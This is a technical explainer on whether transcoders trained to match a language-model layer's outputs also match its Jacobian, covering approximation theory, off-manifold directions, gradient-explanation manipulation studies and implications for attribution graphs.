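# Matching a network's outputs versus matching its Jacobian, and what the difference means for transcoder faithfulness

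## What is a transcoder, and what is it trained to reproduce?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network by the steps of its computation, including which quantities it forms and how they affect one another. One tool for this is a transcoder, which is a substitute for one layer of a language model. It has many more internal units than the original layer, but only a few are active at a time, so a person can inspect the active ones. Researchers train a transcoder to produce outputs close to the layer's outputs. Even when the outputs match closely, the transcoder may compute them differently from the layer.

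### MLP layers and their neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vector passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals its starting value plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

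An MLP layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. The simplest common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each number in the output of $\sigma$ is the activation of one neuron.

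It is hard to study a network one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, so each neuron helps represent several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of superposition and the methods for separating the concepts, including transcoders.

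This explanation is disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong reading of the early examples. It counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also finds a single dominant role for most neurons in a related model, but accepts that some neurons are truly mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But even readable neurons may be too numerous to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests 23 open models and finds that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about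 twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

If neurons turn out to be good enough, researchers can trace a computation through the model's own parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using gradients taken on the neurons. A transcoder replaces the original network with a separately trained one, so its users have to ask how closely the two agree.

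### The Jacobian

We can compare two networks by their outputs or by how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian describes that response. At a given input, it is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed.

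Take a small layer with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2),\quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad y_1 = h_1 + h_2,\quad y_2 = 3h_2$$

At the input $(3, 1)$ the neurons have activations 5 and 2, and the output is $(7, 6)$. Both neurons are active, so near this input the ReLUs have no effect, and the layer reduces to $y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = 3x_1 - 3x_2$. Its Jacobian there is

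$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower right entry, −3, means that raising the second input from 1 to 1.1 lowers the second output by 0.3, from 6 to 5.7. The matrix can be different at other inputs. At $(1, 2)$ the second neuron is off, so the bottom row is all zeros and small changes in either input don't affect the second output.

### The transcoder and its loss

The first detailed study of transcoders came from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Other researchers had already proposed the idea, under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers", without exploring it. The formula has the same shape as an MLP layer:

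$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first matrix is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each hidden unit is a feature with two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input. The feature then adds its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the output in proportion to that activation. For example, in a transcoder for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature whose encoder vector responds most to word pieces such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Eastern European surnames.

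To train the transcoder, researchers run the original model over a large body of text and record what goes into the layer and what comes out. They then adjust the transcoder's weights to lower this loss, averaged over the recorded inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two outputs. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which are never negative, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. This penalty pushes most features to zero on most tokens. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse fit.

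Neither term in the loss contains a derivative, so two transcoders with the same activations and outputs on every training input have the same loss, even if they would respond very differently to a small change in one of those inputs. Later recipes also leave out derivatives. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, drop the sparsity penalty, keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token, and train on the squared output error alone.

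Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term of their loss the "faithfulness loss". They evaluate a trained transcoder by substituting it for the layer and measuring how much worse the model then predicts the next token. Both measures concern outputs, so "value matching" is a clearer name than "faithfulness" for what they reward. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement computes its outputs through the same intermediate steps as the original, with the same causes and effects. A transcoder could match values well and still have low mechanistic faithfulness.

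Sparsity also limits the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian. Only active features contribute to the transcoder's response to small changes, and each contributes a rank-one matrix, the product of its decoder and encoder vectors. With 32 active features, the Jacobian therefore has rank at most 32, meaning that the output can respond in at most 32 independent directions. Paulo and colleagues observe that an MLP layer's local linear map usually has a relatively high rank. A plain transcoder therefore generally can't match the layer's Jacobian exactly, so it matters which parts of the response it keeps. Paulo and colleagues add a skip connection, a single linear map from input to output that runs alongside the features on every token, which lowers the reconstruction error.

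### Representation and computation

Transcoders grew out of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has the same encoder-decoder structure and the same kind of penalty, but it is trained to reproduce its own input, so the loss compares $\text{SAE}(x)$ with $x$. It breaks up a vector that the model has already produced. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might split the vector at the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and sports.

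An SAE represents a vector as roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. Anyone can add up those directions and compare the sum with the vector to see what is missing. The features may be badly chosen or too narrow, which makes the model's computation hard to follow in terms of them, but the sum still describes the vector. A transcoder is used to support a causal claim, that the output came about because certain features responded to certain parts of the input. Adding up the decoder vectors checks the output but doesn't test that causal claim.

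In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) describes the move from SAEs to transcoders as a switch from modelling representation to modelling computation, and he thinks the field underrated how large a change this was. He asks readers to treat the note's claims with low confidence. He worries that a transcoder can have readable features and low error on familiar data while using a different mechanism from the original layer, one that may generalise differently to unfamiliar data. In a small example he built, a transcoder memorises a data point that the original layer treats like any other. He suggests the danger is limited because a transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after every layer, with only one nonlinear step in which to do it. This leaves much less room for a different mechanism than matching only the final answer would.

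Researchers accepted the risk because SAEs make it hard to trace causes. If one SAE describes the vector before an MLP layer and another describes the vector after it, an earlier feature affects a later one through the layer's neurons, possibly a great many of them. The size of the effect depends on which neurons the input activates, so a connection measured on one sentence may not hold on the next. Transcoder features bypass the neurons, which makes the connections between them simple enough to write down.

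### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The tracing method in wide use comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace all the MLP layers of a model at once and call the result a replacement model. They compare two ways of building it. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is thus a sum over the features of every layer up to that point:

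$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. The training loss is again a squared output error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token (a count known as L0), and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. A CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. The replacement model for the 18-layer network picks the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, which excludes prompts that the original gets wrong or that are easy for it.

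From a replacement model researchers compute an attribution graph, which shows for a single prompt how the active features influence each other and the output. The nodes are mainly features, tokens of the prompt and candidate next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a derivative: the rate at which the input to the target's nonlinearity changes with the source's activation, with attention patterns and normalisation held fixed. For two PLT features on the same token, leaving out any influence through attention, $w_{s \to t}$ is simply the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues derive this in a few steps. The target reads the residual stream through its encoder vector, and the residual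 stream is a sum of layer outputs. They replace the earlier MLP layer's output in that sum by the transcoder's output and split the latter into its features. The replacement step relies on the two outputs being close. It brings in the transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors, and nothing in the derivation compares these with the weights of the layer.

Suppose an earlier feature writes a vector $d_s$ into the residual stream. In the graph, its effect reaches the next transcoder's active features through the edges and leaves through their decoder vectors. Summed over those features, the effect per unit of activation is $J_{\text{TC}}\,d_s$, where $J_{\text{TC}}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian. In the original model, a small change along $d_s$ has the effect $J_{\text{MLP}}\,d_s$ per unit, where $J_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's Jacobian. If these two effects differ, the edges misdescribe the layer,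 even where the transcoder and the MLP have identical outputs.

At the input $(3, 1)$, the small layer from before outputs $(7, 6)$. A transcoder with one active feature, whose activation is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2)$ and whose decoder vector is $(7, 6)$, reproduces this output with zero error, because the activation is 1. Suppose an earlier feature, with activation 1, supplied the second input by writing the vector $(0, 1)$. The transcoder's feature does not depend on the second input, so the edge between the two features has weight zero, and the graph shows the earlier feature as irrelevant to this layer. But removing the earlier feature from the original network changes the layer's input to $(3, 0)$ and its output to $(6, 9)$, so the earlier feature lowers the second output by 3.

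This transcoder had to fit only one input, whereas a real one has to fit a great many (about 3 billion training tokens for the largest 18-layer CLT), and each additional input leaves it less freedom. It is hard to say in general how much freedom remains. Shi and colleagues note that the edge weights belong to the substitute, and that the derivation doesn't bound the error in the attributions that results from the approximation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with zero error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the model's. They add error terms that make the outputs exact on the prompt under study, but these terms are constants, so they don't change the Jacobian.

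People use attribution graphs to make causal claims about what happens inside a model, but the transcoders behind those graphs are trained to match outputs. How much can we infer from matching outputs about the mechanism that produced them?

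## When do two functions agree in value but not in derivative?

A function's derivative at a point depends only on its values near that point, so if a transcoder's outputs equaled the layer's outputs throughout a region of input space, their Jacobians would also be equal there. Value matching is weaker than Jacobian matching when the outputs are only approximately equal, or when the training inputs don't cover some directions. Both conditions hold for transcoders trained on language models.

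### Exact equality

Let $f$ be the original layer, $g$ its replacement, and $e = g - f$ the difference between their outputs. Suppose $e$ is zero on an open region, meaning a region in which every point has some room around it in all directions. The derivative of $e$ at a point $x$ along a direction $v$ is

$$\lim_{t \to 0} \frac{e(x + tv) - e(x)}{t}$$

Once $t$ is small enough, $x + tv$ also lies in the region. Both terms in the numerator are then zero, and so is the derivative. This holds for every direction $v$, so $J_f = J_g$ at $x$. ReLU networks have no derivative at their kinks, which are the inputs where a neuron switches on or off, but the argument works at all other points.

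If $J_f = J_g$ on a connected open region, $f$ and $g$ differ by a constant there. This is because $e$ stays the same along any path inside the region, and some path joins any two of its points. For example, $x^2$ and $x^2 + 5$ have the same derivative everywhere. If the outputs also match at one point, the constant is zero and the functions are equal throughout the region.

The kinks of a ReLU network don't cause a problem here, because its output is continuous, but jumps can. A staircase function, for example, has zero slope on every step but still rises. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use the JumpReLU activation function, which stays at zero until its input passes a threshold and then jumps to the input's value. Such a transcoder could have the right Jacobian on both sides of a threshold and still be off by a different constant on each side. Transcoders that keep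 only the $k$ largest activations can also jump at inputs where one feature displaces another.

A plain transcoder usually can't match a layer's outputs exactly throughout an open region, because its few active features usually give its Jacobian a lower rank than the layer's. At any input where the ranks differ, the Jacobians differ, so the outputs can't be equal throughout any neighbourhood of that input. The transcoder may still match the layer's output exactly at that input, or on a thin set of inputs containing it.

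### Small errors with steep slopes

For approximate agreement, consider this difference between two functions of one variable, together with its slope:

$$e(x) = \varepsilon \sin\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad e'(x) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the difference between the two functions never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 100 because it oscillates with a wavelength of about 0.0006. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the functions get closer in value while the largest gap between their slopes grows without limit. A bound on the value error alone therefore can't guarantee a bound on the slope error.

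A ReLU network cannot produce an exact sine wave, but three ReLU units are enough for a triangular bump:

$$b(x) = 10\,\text{ReLU}(x + 0.001) - 20\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 10\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.001)$$

Two functions can differ by a narrow bump that is zero up to $x = -0.001$, rises with slope 10 to a height of 0.01 at $x = 0$, then falls at the same rate to zero at $x = 0.001$ and stays there. The integral of the bump's square over all $x$ is about $6.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The integral of its squared slope is 0.2, three million times as much. A transcoder that differed from its layer by such a bump would have almost no reconstruction error.

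Two norms make the comparison precise. The $L^2$ norm measures the size of the difference in values. The Sobolev norm $H^1$ adds the size of the difference in Jacobians:

$$\|e\|_{L^2}^2 = \int \|e(x)\|^2\,dx, \qquad \|e\|_{H^1}^2 = \int \|e(x)\|^2\,dx + \int \|J_e(x)\|_F^2\,dx$$

The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The kinks of a ReLU network don't affect the second integral because they have zero volume.

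The extra term in the $H^1$ norm can't be negative, so $\|e\|_{L^2} \le \|e\|_{H^1}$, and two functions that are close in $H^1$ are also close in $L^2$. The converse fails, since on the interval from 0 to 1 the sine wave above has a squared $L^2$ norm of about 0.00005 but a squared $H^1$ norm of about 5,000. Reconstruction error is a squared $L^2$ distance that weights each input by how often it occurs in the training data.

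*Error bounds in Sobolev norms* (Li and Yang, 2026) gives an equivalent form of the $H^1$ norm that shows where the discrepancy comes from. Any difference between two functions is a sum of waves, and a wave with frequency $\xi$ counts about $(1 + |\xi|)^2$ times as much in the squared $H^1$ norm as in the squared $L^2$ norm. The ripple has a frequency of 10,000, so it counts about a hundred million times as much in the squared $H^1$ norm, even though it adds little to the value error.

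The slopes can also be wrong without any fine ripples if the value error is as large as it is in practice. Let $f(x) = x$, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and take this replacement with two ReLU units:

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) - 2\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Let $f(x) = x$, with $x$ uniform on $[0, 1]$, and approximate it with a function $g$ that stays at 1/6 for the first third of the interval, rises with slope 2 to 5/6, and stays there for the last third. The mean squared error is 1/108 and the variance of $f$ is 1/12, so the normalised error is 1/9, or about 11%. The slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere, but the slope of $g$ is 0 on two thirds of the inputs and 2 on the rest. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model has nearly the same normalised error, 11.5%. An error of that size can occur even when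 the slopes are badly wrong, though this doesn't show that the transcoder's slopes are wrong in the same way.

### When closeness carries over

Close derivatives do imply close values, up to a constant. This follows from the Poincaré inequality. On a convex region with diameter $D$, it takes the form

$$\|e - \bar{e}\|_{L^2} \le \frac{D}{\pi}\,\|J_e\|_{L^2}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of $e$ over the region. If the region has diameter 1 and the typical (root-mean-square) slope error is 0.1, the typical value error is at most about 0.03 once the average error has been subtracted.

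The factor $D/\pi$ assumes that all parts of the region count equally. It can be much larger if most inputs fall in two clusters with very few in between. The difference $e$ could then be nearly constant within each cluster but have a different value in each. It would change in the gap, but so few inputs lie there that the average slope error would stay small.

To go from values to derivatives we need an extra assumption, that the slope of the difference doesn't change too quickly. Suppose $e$ is a function of one variable that never exceeds $\delta$ in size, and its second derivative never exceeds $M$. Over a step of length $h$, the value of $e$ can change by at most $2\delta$, so its average slope over the step is at most $2\delta/h$. The slope at the start of the step differs from this average by at most $Mh/2$. This gives

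$$|e'(x)| \le \frac{2\delta}{h} + \frac{Mh}{2}$$

The step $h = 2\sqrt{\delta/M}$ minimizes the bound, giving $2\sqrt{\delta M}$, which is Landau's inequality for functions on a half-line. On the whole line, the factor 2 improves to $\sqrt{2}$, so if the value error is at most 0.01 and the second derivative is at most 1, the slope error is at most about 0.14. The ripple is consistent with this bound because its second derivative reaches a million.

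ReLU kinks weaken this result. The slope jumps at a kink, so no finite $M$ bounds the second derivative. Many language models use smooth nonlinearities in their MLP layers, but a ReLU transcoder still introduces kinks into the difference between the two functions.

A similar argument works if we replace the second derivative with the total change in slope. Suppose the slope of $e$ changes by at most $V$ in total over a stretch of length $h$. The average slope over the stretch is still at most $2\delta/h$, so the slope at any point in it is at most $2\delta/h + V$. In a ReLU transcoder, $V$ depends on the features that switch on or off along the stretch. When a feature switches, the output's slope changes by its decoder vector times the dot product of its encoder vector with the direction of travel. Low error therefore implies nearly correct derivatives along a long stretch with few or weak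 switches, but not necessarily where many strong features switch within a short distance.

### The cost of approximating derivatives

A wide enough network can approximate a smooth function and its first derivatives together, even with ReLU units. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in $W^{s,p}$ norms* (Gühring, Kutyniok and Petersen, 2019) gives network sizes that are enough for a required accuracy $\varepsilon$. The results cover functions of $d$ variables on a unit cube that have $n \geq 2$ derivatives of bounded size. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$ weights are enough to approximate the values of any such function to within $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon^{-d/(n-1)}$ weights are enough to approximate its first derivatives as well.

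With four variables, two derivatives and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about ten thousand weights to match values and a hundred million to match both values and derivatives. The difference is much smaller for very smooth functions. With ten derivatives instead of two, the figures are about 6 and 8, again without the constants.

Gühring and colleagues also prove lower bounds, with half the exponents of the upper bounds. A network architecture that can approximate every function in the class needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2n)}$ weights to approximate values and $\varepsilon^{-d/(2(n-1))}$ to approximate derivatives. The lower bound for derivatives never exceeds the upper bound for values, so these theorems don't establish whether derivatives always need more weights. In both the upper and lower bounds, approximating derivatives loses one order of smoothness.

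Transcoders have only one hidden layer, whereas the networks in these constructions get deeper as the accuracy increases. For networks with one hidden layer, Li and Yang show that the error in values and derivatives together falls at least as fast as $W^{-(n-1)/d}$, where $W$ is the number of hidden units, $n$ is the number of derivatives the target function has, and $d is the number of input variables. An earlier result for values alone gives $W^{-n/d}$. Both rates require $n$ to be below $(d+3)/2$ and the output weights to be allowed to grow large enough. At these rates, with four variables and two derivatives, halving the error takes 4 times as many units for values alone and 16 times as many for values and derivatives.

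We can't use these rates to predict how large a transcoder should be. They give absurdly large numbers when the input has thousands of dimensions, as an MLP layer's can. They also describe the hardest function in a very broad class, and an MLP layer is much more specific. If the layer uses ReLU, a transcoder could match both its values and its Jacobian exactly by copying each neuron as a feature, but it would then be no sparser than the layer, which defeats the purpose of a transcoder. The number of active features is probably a tighter constraint than width, since extra width doesn't raise the rank of the Jacobian if the same number of features stays active.

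### Inputs that leave directions out

Approximate agreement is only half of the problem. Derivatives can also differ when the outputs match perfectly on every training input.

Matching a layer's outputs on a finite set of training inputs doesn't constrain its Jacobian at those inputs. For any training input $x_0$ and any matrix $A$, we can add to the layer the function $A(x - x_0)$, faded smoothly to zero before the nearest other training input. The added function is zero at $x_0$, so no training output changes, but the Jacobian at $x_0$ changes by $A$. We could do the same at every other training input, with a different matrix each time. If the added function fades to zero close enough to $x_0$, it also stays tiny everywhere. A real transcoder is too small to make a separate adjustment for each of billions of tokens, which rules out most of these constructions.

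More data would fill in the gaps between the points, but they might still miss some directions. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and every input has $x_2 = 0$. The functions

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 100\,x_2$$

are equal on the whole line of possible data, and their Jacobians are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 100)$. The data fix the derivative along the line and leave the derivative across it completely open.

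The same holds for a curved surface. If $f$ and $g$ are equal on the surface, they are equal along every curve within it, so by the chain rule $J_f v = J_g v$ for every direction $v$ tangent to the surface. Their derivatives in other directions can differ. If the data fill a 100-dimensional surface in a 4,000-dimensional space, then at each input the derivatives must match along 100 independent directions but are unconstrained along the remaining 3,900.

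Real data are rarely this clean. They mostly vary a lot in some directions and a little in others. We can work out what happens then if $e$ is linear, $e(x) = E(x - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average input. Let $v_k$ be the principal directions of the data (the perpendicular directions in which the inputs vary independently of each other, to first order) and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along $v_k$. The mean squared value error and the squared Jacobian error are

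$$\sum_k \lambda_k \|E v_k\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k \|E v_k\|^2$$

The value error weights the squared slope error in each direction by the input variance in that direction, while the Jacobian error weights all directions equally. A slope error of 100 in a direction with variance 0.0001 therefore adds as much to the value error as a slope error of 1 in a direction with variance 1. In the extreme case, the inputs lie on a perfectly flat surface and the variance in some directions is zero.

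Image data vary much more in some directions than in others. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%.

Gradient descent doesn't necessarily learn sensible weights in directions that the training data leave unconstrained. Each update to a neuron's input weights is a linear combination of the training inputs, so any part of the weights perpendicular to the span of those inputs keeps its random initial value. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) notes this for ReLU networks trained on regression, which is also the transcoder's task.

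Melamed and colleagues prove what follows for the gradient in a related case, a two-layer ReLU classifier whose training data lie in a linear subspace. They train only the first layer. If $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at an input, and $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are perpendicular to the data, then with high probability the gradient has a perpendicular part of size at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

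With half the neurons active and half the dimensions perpendicular, this is about 0.35. They also show that, under further conditions, a small step in a perpendicular direction is enough to flip the classifier's prediction. Starting from smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces the effect.

Shrinking the perpendicular part doesn't solve the problem for a transcoder, which is meant to copy the layer's response. The layer may respond strongly in directions that the data rarely explore, and a transcoder with no response there would also be wrong. The theorem also doesn't carry over exactly, because optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, such as Adam, can move the weights outside the span of the data. In addition, residual stream vectors probably have some variance in every direction. If so, training does correct the response in the rarely explored directions, but only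 weakly, because errors there add little to the value loss.

Matching only the Jacobians can fail when the data fall into separate clusters, because the outputs can be off by a different constant in each cluster. For example, they could be 5 too high in one cluster and 3 too low in another, with the correct Jacobian in both. Matching the value at one input in each cluster would remove these offsets, so it makes sense to match both values and Jacobians, as the $H^1$ norm does.

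### Manipulated explanations

A common way to explain an image classifier's decision is to compute the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels and show the pixels with large derivatives as the important ones. Because two classifiers can agree in value but not in derivative, someone could change the explanation without changing the decision. Researchers have done this deliberately to produce misleading explanations.

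In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) adjusted an input image very slightly so that the network's output stayed nearly the same but the explanation matched a target they chose. For example, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation map of a picture of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods and four network architectures. In the main experiment, which used 100 images for each explanation method, no predicted class changed, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

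"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" traces the change in gradient at constant output to curvature. The inputs that share an output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Replacing ReLU with the smooth function $\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, gives a bound. The direction of the gradient changes by at most $\beta C$ times the distance along the surface, where $C$ depends on the weights. In the ReLU limit this bound becomes useless, as Landau's inequality does, because the second derivative is unbounded. Computing the explanation of a manipulated input with a small $\beta$ recovers the original input's explanation map.

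This experiment compares one network's gradients at two nearby inputs, rather than two networks with the same values. It still suggests caution about comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's at a single input. If gradients change this much over a tiny distance, the Jacobian at one point may not describe how the output responds to an input change of any realistic size.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020), from the same research group, covers the case of two networks by changing the model and leaving the input alone. In its simple example, a bank decides on loans by a weighted sum of gender and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 40% of income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant,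 and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. The explanation now points to the applicant's finances, although the bank discriminates exactly as before.

Their general theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface $S$ in a $D$-dimensional space, with $d$ much smaller than $D$, and that the classifier $g$ has bounded derivatives. For any target explanation, there is then another classifier $\tilde{g}$ that equals $g$ on all of $S$ and whose gradient is close to the target at every point of $S$. The squared difference between the gradient and the target, averaged over the $D$ components, is at most $d/D$.

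The proof builds $\tilde{g}$ piece by piece. Near any point of the surface, we can choose coordinates that fall into two groups: $d$ coordinates $u$ that run along the surface, and $D - d$ coordinates $w$ that are zero on it. In these coordinates, define

$$F(u, w) = g(u, 0) + r(u) \cdot w$$

where $r(u)$ is a vector that we are free to choose at each point of the surface. On the surface $w$ is zero, so $F$ equals $g$ there. The derivatives of $F$ in the directions away from the surface are the entries of $r(u)$, which we can set to the target's values. Smooth weights that add up to one then blend these local pieces into a single function. All the pieces agree on the surface, so blending doesn't disturb the values or the derivatives there. Only the $d$ components along the surface can differ from the target. After both gradients have been rescaled so that every component lies between −0.5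 and 0.5, each of these contributes at most 1 to the sum of squares, which gives the bound $d/D$.

The bound is an average over all components, so it can be small even if the components along the surface have large errors. If those components are the ones that matter, the manipulated explanation may not be very convincing. The theorem also only establishes that a suitable function exists, and a network of ordinary size might not be able to represent it.

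Anders and colleagues therefore tested the idea on ordinary image classifiers. They trained copies to keep the original outputs while producing gradients in the shape of the number 42. The explanations had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The mean squared change in the output probabilities was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The manipulation also worked on images the copies had not seen in training.

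The same work offers evidence that the derivatives along the data surface are much harder to manipulate. When Anders and colleagues estimated the surface's tangent directions at each image and kept only the part of the gradient along them, the original and manipulated models had similar explanations. Models trained specifically to manipulate these projected explanations were much less successful. However, estimating the tangent directions for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and the researchers expected larger image sets to be difficult.

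In these experiments, the copy was trained to have a misleading gradient, which is not a goal of transcoder training. The results show how much a copy's gradient can vary while its outputs still match the original's. Ordinary transcoder training may or may not produce a misleading gradient.

### What follows for a transcoder

When a transcoder has zero error on its whole training distribution, its Jacobian is correct throughout any open region that the possible inputs fill. If the inputs fill only a thinner surface, the transcoder responds correctly to changes along the surface, but zero error doesn't constrain its response to changes that move off it. With small but nonzero error, even the response along the surface can be wrong at individual inputs, though it can't be consistently wrong over a long distance.

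This makes value matching more informative about some changes than about others. If the transcoder's error is at most $\delta$ at two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, its estimate of how the output changes between them is off by at most $2\delta$. So if a researcher replaces one word in a prompt and both versions resemble the training text, a transcoder with low error will give roughly the right change in the layer's output. Attribution graphs instead depend on the derivative at $x$ along the decoder vector of an earlier feature. A step along that vector, with everything else held fixed, may lead to an input unlike any in the training data.

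A transcoder can closely match a layer's outputs but not its derivatives when input features usually occur together. Suppose one earlier feature writes to $x_1$ and another to $x_2$, and the two have the same activation on all training text. The layer computes $y = x_1$ and the transcoder computes $y = x_2$. The transcoder has zero error on this text, and it responds correctly when both features change together. The graph attributes the output to the second feature, even though only the first affects it in the original model. Switching off the first feature would reduce the layer's output to zero but leave the transcoder's unchanged.

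Occasional exceptions in the training text would do little to correct this. If each feature has activation 0 or 1, and they differ on one token in a thousand, the mean squared error is 0.001. If each feature is active about half the time, the normalised error is 0.4%, far below that of current transcoders.

Wrong derivatives can also produce wrong values when the transcoders run together. Ameisen and colleagues train their transcoders on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model earlier transcoders slightly alter the inputs to later ones, which can move those inputs off the data surface. With $e = 100\,x_2$, an upstream error that shifts $x_2$ by 0.01 produces an output error of 1, even though the transcoder was exact on every original input. This is one way errors can compound across layers, a problem Ameisen and colleagues report.

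Ameisen and colleagues use error terms to correct the replacement model's outputs on a prompt, then compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and gets worse further away. This comparison overstates the corrected model's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the derivative at its point, while the error terms guarantee only the value. Matching the Jacobian as well would make the comparison accurate, but it would not show that the two models use the same algorithm, since different algorithms can compute the same function and therefore have the same Jacobian everywhere.

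## How much does a Jacobian reveal about the algorithm?

Different algorithms can share a Jacobian, but the Jacobian reveals a good deal about how a network is built. For a single hidden ReLU layer, the Jacobians at different inputs usually determine the weights of every neuron. The Jacobians determine less about the weights when a network has a skip connection or several layers.

### The Jacobian as a sum over neurons

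Let $w_i$ be the input weights of neuron $i$ in a ReLU MLP layer, $b_i$ its bias and $u_i$ its output weights. While the neuron is active, it adds $u_i(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$ to the output. Like an active transcoder feature, it therefore contributes a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian: the outer product $u_i w_i^\top$, whose entries are the products of an output weight and an input weight. The layer's Jacobian is

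$$J(x) = \sum_{i \text{ active at } x} u_i w_i^\top$$

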